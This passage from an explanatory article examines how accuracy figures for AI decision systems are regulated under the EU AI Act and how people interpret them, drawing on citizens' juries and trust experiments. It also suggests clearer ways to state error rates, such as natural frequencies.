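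This exemption could last for years. Once a developer has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules. A company that buys an unchanged recruitment classifier in 2029 might therefore not be told how accurate it is. Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* warn that developers will rush their riskiest systems to market before the deadline. The exemption also rewards developers for leaving an old design alone, even when it needs updating. Stating a known error rate would not require a redesign, so requiring it would avoid the objection that companies should not have to redesign products they sold lawfully.

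### The missing standards

The EU gave the lack of technical standards as one of its main reasons for the delay. The Act requires developers to achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy, but relies on standards to explain how. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write specifications on subjects including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers do not have to follow the standards, but once the EU has formally adopted one, a developer that follows it benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement unless there is evidence otherwise.

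The standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. When the Omnibus took effect in late July 2026, White & Case still described many of the standards and guidelines as under development.

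National supervision is also behind schedule. Member states were supposed to appoint their authorities by August 2025, but a year later only a few had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk in May 2026.

The accuracy standard's value to affected people depends largely on what it requires developers to report. If it requires only a single accuracy percentage, the welfare office's supplier can declare one and be presumed to have complied. If it requires the confusion matrix counts, the threshold and the base rate of the test data, the office could estimate how many of its own flags will be wrong, then check that estimate against real cases.

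## What people make of an accuracy figure

Better rules and standards could show more people error rates, but a figure helps only those who can use it. A year after Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance was useful, or to whom. One difficulty is that researchers have measured different things. Many test whether an accuracy figure makes people trust a system, fewer test whether people understand the figure, and fewer still test whether it helps them notice or contest a wrong decision. An applicant flagged by the welfare office's classifier may trust it more after reading that it is "95 percent accurate", and so give up a challenge she would have won.

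### The citizens' juries

Before writing its guidance on explaining AI decisions, the ICO wanted to know how much the public valued explanations. With a patient-safety research centre in Manchester, it commissioned two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence for several days before voting on a policy question. The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants, aiming to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and views on automation (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). One jury sat in Manchester and the other in Coventry, with 18 jurors each. Each juror received £500 for five days in February 2019.

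The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes the three imaginary systems the jurors chose between. The first was 75 percent accurate and could explain its decisions fully, the second was 85 percent accurate and could explain them partly, and the third was 95 percent accurate and could not explain them at all. They voted separately on four uses, the last of which was choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

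| Votes out of 36 | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors thought a patient needed a correct answer quickly and could do little with the reasons for it. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". For jobs and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that people could challenge decisions, improve their chances next time and check for bias. They also put less weight on accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that a job always has one best candidate. This is a reasonable objection to the figure itself, since a system can be 95 percent accurate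 only if somebody has decided what the right answers are.

The votes depended on the choice the organisers offered. The ICO acknowledges that highly accurate systems can often be explained, that the juries may have overemphasised accuracy, and that they left out robustness. It also admits that its questions may have led jurors to imagine themselves among the majority who receive correct decisions. Some industry representatives who discussed the results doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey study, has a similar limitation, because it told participants that more accurate systems are often harder to explain.

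The witnesses may have influenced the votes too. On the medical uses, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. On the other two uses, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal-justice experts, but not from a rejected candidate or an offender. In the recruitment vote, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between all three.

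The ICO suggested that people who don't want to hear a system's reasoning may still want to know how somebody checked that it was safe. A juror who accepts a 95 percent accurate system without an explanation has all the more reason to ask how that figure was obtained.

### Stated and observed accuracy

The jurors had to take the figures as given. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) examined how far people believe such a figure, and how seeing the model at work affects that belief. They recruited 1,994 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants guessed whether one person wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Some read that the model had been right in 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of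 earlier cases, while others were given no accuracy figure. All participants saw the same predictions, and after 20 dates they learned that the model had got 80 percent of them right.

Before this feedback, participants who had read "90 percent" or "95 percent" followed the model more often than the rest, while a figure of 60 or 70 percent made little difference compared with no figure. Stated accuracy had a modest effect, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback (η² = 0.061) and about 1 percent after it. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect, though ten cents is far less than a benefit payment.

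Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 participants, varied how well the model did in the first 20 cases. When it got only 11 right, people who had read "90 percent" no longer followed it significantly more often than those who had read "60 percent". A wider gap between the stated figures, 50 versus 90 percent, still had an effect. The participants had good reason to doubt the higher figure, because a model with 90 percent accuracy would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20 cases. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also found that accuracy affected trust more than the faithfulness of the explanations did.

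A flagged benefit applicant sees only her own case, not 20 she could learn from, and may not find out for months whether the decision was right. Her position is closer to that of the participants before they received feedback, when the stated accuracy figure had its largest effect.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score, the model's estimate of the chance that a particular prediction was correct. This score is closer to what affected people want to know, although it can be badly calibrated. The table gives the effects after the feedback as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

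| What participants saw | Belief that predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of low confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

High confidence scores made people believe the predictions more, but did not make people act on them more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants may have anchored on the score, since they stated their belief on the same scale from 0 to 1. Each participant also saw either only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment could not establish whether people can use confidence scores to tell a doubtful prediction from a safe one. An applicant would have to do this if the office told her that her score was just over the threshold.

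Both studies used low-stakes guesses about strangers' dates, and both came out before ChatGPT. People's expectations of AI may have changed since then.

### When a high figure misleads

For *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 179 people, nearly all with degrees, to judge four loan applications with a model's help. They told half the participants that the model was 96 percent accurate and the other half that it was 63 percent accurate. The model was actually 85 percent accurate, but the researchers chose two cases it got right and two it got wrong. Participants agreed with it in more than three of the four cases on average, so they accepted at least some of its mistakes.

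Those who had read "96 percent" made slightly fewer correct decisions, by 0.26 out of four (*d* = 0.34). This is weak evidence that a high accuracy figure makes people careless. The researchers had also split participants into three groups by the type of explanation they received, and almost the whole gap came from one group, where those who had read "96 percent" averaged 1.70 against 2.39. In the other two groups, they averaged 2.14 against 2.13 and 2.27 against 2.39. Participants made each decision before seeing that case's explanation, but after the first case they had seen explanations for earlier ones. The gap may therefore partly reflect those explanations, or chance, rather than the accuracy figure.

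Participants could change their decisions after seeing the explanation for each case. Only counterfactual explanations significantly improved their decisions, by 0.31 out of four (*d* = 0.43). These explanations describe what would have had to be different for the model to reach another result, and the EU's highest court suggested a similar kind in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The improvement was clear only among people who had read "63 percent", and each of the six groups had only about 30 members. Participants were most satisfied with if-then rules, which did not significantly improve their decisions. A deployer that tested explanations by asking people how much they liked them could therefore choose a type that doesn't help.

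*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026) reports a more troubling experiment. Correll, Havens and Nourani built a model that predicted every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7 percent accurate, because most candidates pass and Black men were a small part of the data. A model that predicted everyone would pass would have been 94.8 percent accurate.

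The researchers showed 83 people the profiles of eight candidates, along with the model's predictions. One group received only basic information about where the model came from. Another also saw the model's accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics along with charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it showed how the model worked.

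The third group agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the other two groups, and trusted it significantly more than the first group did. The accuracy statistics alone did not significantly increase trust, but people who saw them rated the model as fairer across races, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.9 in the first group. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either group given more information. Nobody fully worked out the rule.

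These results come from a small sample and a deliberately extreme model. The researchers also withheld the breakdown by race and gender, which would have shown that the model was wrong about every Black man who went on to pass. The experiment is therefore evidence against selective disclosure rather than against disclosing performance in general.

### Natural frequencies

How a deployer words a figure may matter as much as which figure it chooses. Suppose the welfare office tells an applicant that 1 percent of claims are fraudulent, and that its classifier flags 80 percent of fraudulent claims and 5 percent of honest ones. She would have to combine three percentages to find out how often a flag is right. The same facts are easier to use as natural frequencies, which are counts of what happens in a single group of people. Of every 1,000 applicants, 10 make fraudulent claims, and the classifier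 flags 8 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 honest applicants, so about 8 of every 58 flags are right. The counts already include the base rate, so she only has to add and compare.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave students problems of this kind. The students answered about half correctly when the problems used natural frequencies and about a fifth when they used percentages. Later experiments have mostly confirmed the advantage, but with lower scores. In a meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) put the average at 24 percent correct with natural frequencies and 4 percent without them, so most people got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies.

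With the sentence "Of 100 people we flag, 14 are guilty", the applicant doesn't have to calculate anything. The classic experiments support this wording only indirectly, because they tested whether people could work out such a result, not what they did when they were given it. The wording also states who is being counted, which "14 percent" alone does not, and so leaves less room for the confusion of the inverse.

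At least one experiment has expressed a model's accuracy as a frequency. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people used a model to help them detect deception. Stating the model's accuracy increased their trust in it, even when the stated accuracy was only 50 percent. Explaining the figure as a frequency lowered trust, and "50 percent" then had almost the same effect as no figure. This suggests that the frequency made people notice how poor the model was. But the frequency described overall accuracy, so the result does not establish whether flagged people would understand their own chance of being innocent if it were given as a frequency. Stating a model's accuracy also does not always raise trust. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), an accuracy statement combined with guidelines had no significant effect.

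### From understanding to a challenge

Understanding an accuracy figure may not help people make better use of the system. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports two experiments, with 281 and 248 participants, that used analogies to explain an accuracy of 75 percent to people predicting the outcome of loan applications. The analogies did not help people follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. He and colleagues conclude that familiar analogies can make the figure clearer without improving decisions, and suspect that participants overestimated their own skill.

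Understanding a system can also mean being able to predict what it will do. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social-media posts. Participants predicted the rankings well when an algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it much as they would. Otherwise, they did little better than chance. The researchers note that predicting what an algorithm will do is different from detecting its errors. For example, an applicant might correctly predict that the office will flag anyone with three recent addresses, but not know that most people it flags for this are honest.

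In the dating, loan and exam experiments, participants judged strangers and could overrule the model with a click. Someone who has been refused a benefit can't overrule the system, knows far more about her own case than the participants knew about the strangers, and has a strong motive to object whether or not the system was right. If the system flagged her, she also needs to know its positive predictive value, but in research cited by Yin and colleagues, people judging classifiers for four hypothetical uses, such as monitoring electricity, cared more about sensitivity.

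People with a personal stake play only a minor part in these studies. The kidney patient spoke to the jurors but had no vote. One participant in the bar-exam experiment was a law student, who thought the model unfair and wrote that "a person is not just their data". Real disputes offer some evidence, but neither Orion Newby's case against Adelphi University nor the Participation Council's objections in Amsterdam depended on how often the system was wrong.

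A welfare office could test this more directly by randomly sending flagged applicants one of two letters and comparing who challenges the flag. One letter would say that the classifier is 95 percent accurate overall, and the other that 86 in 100 flagged applicants are innocent. The better letter would lead more wrongly flagged people to object without having the same effect on the rest. The total number of challenges would not be enough to judge this, because a letter that prompted everyone to object, guilty or not, would mostly create work. Trust would also be a poor measure of success, since an applicant who trusted this classifier's flags would usually be mistaken.
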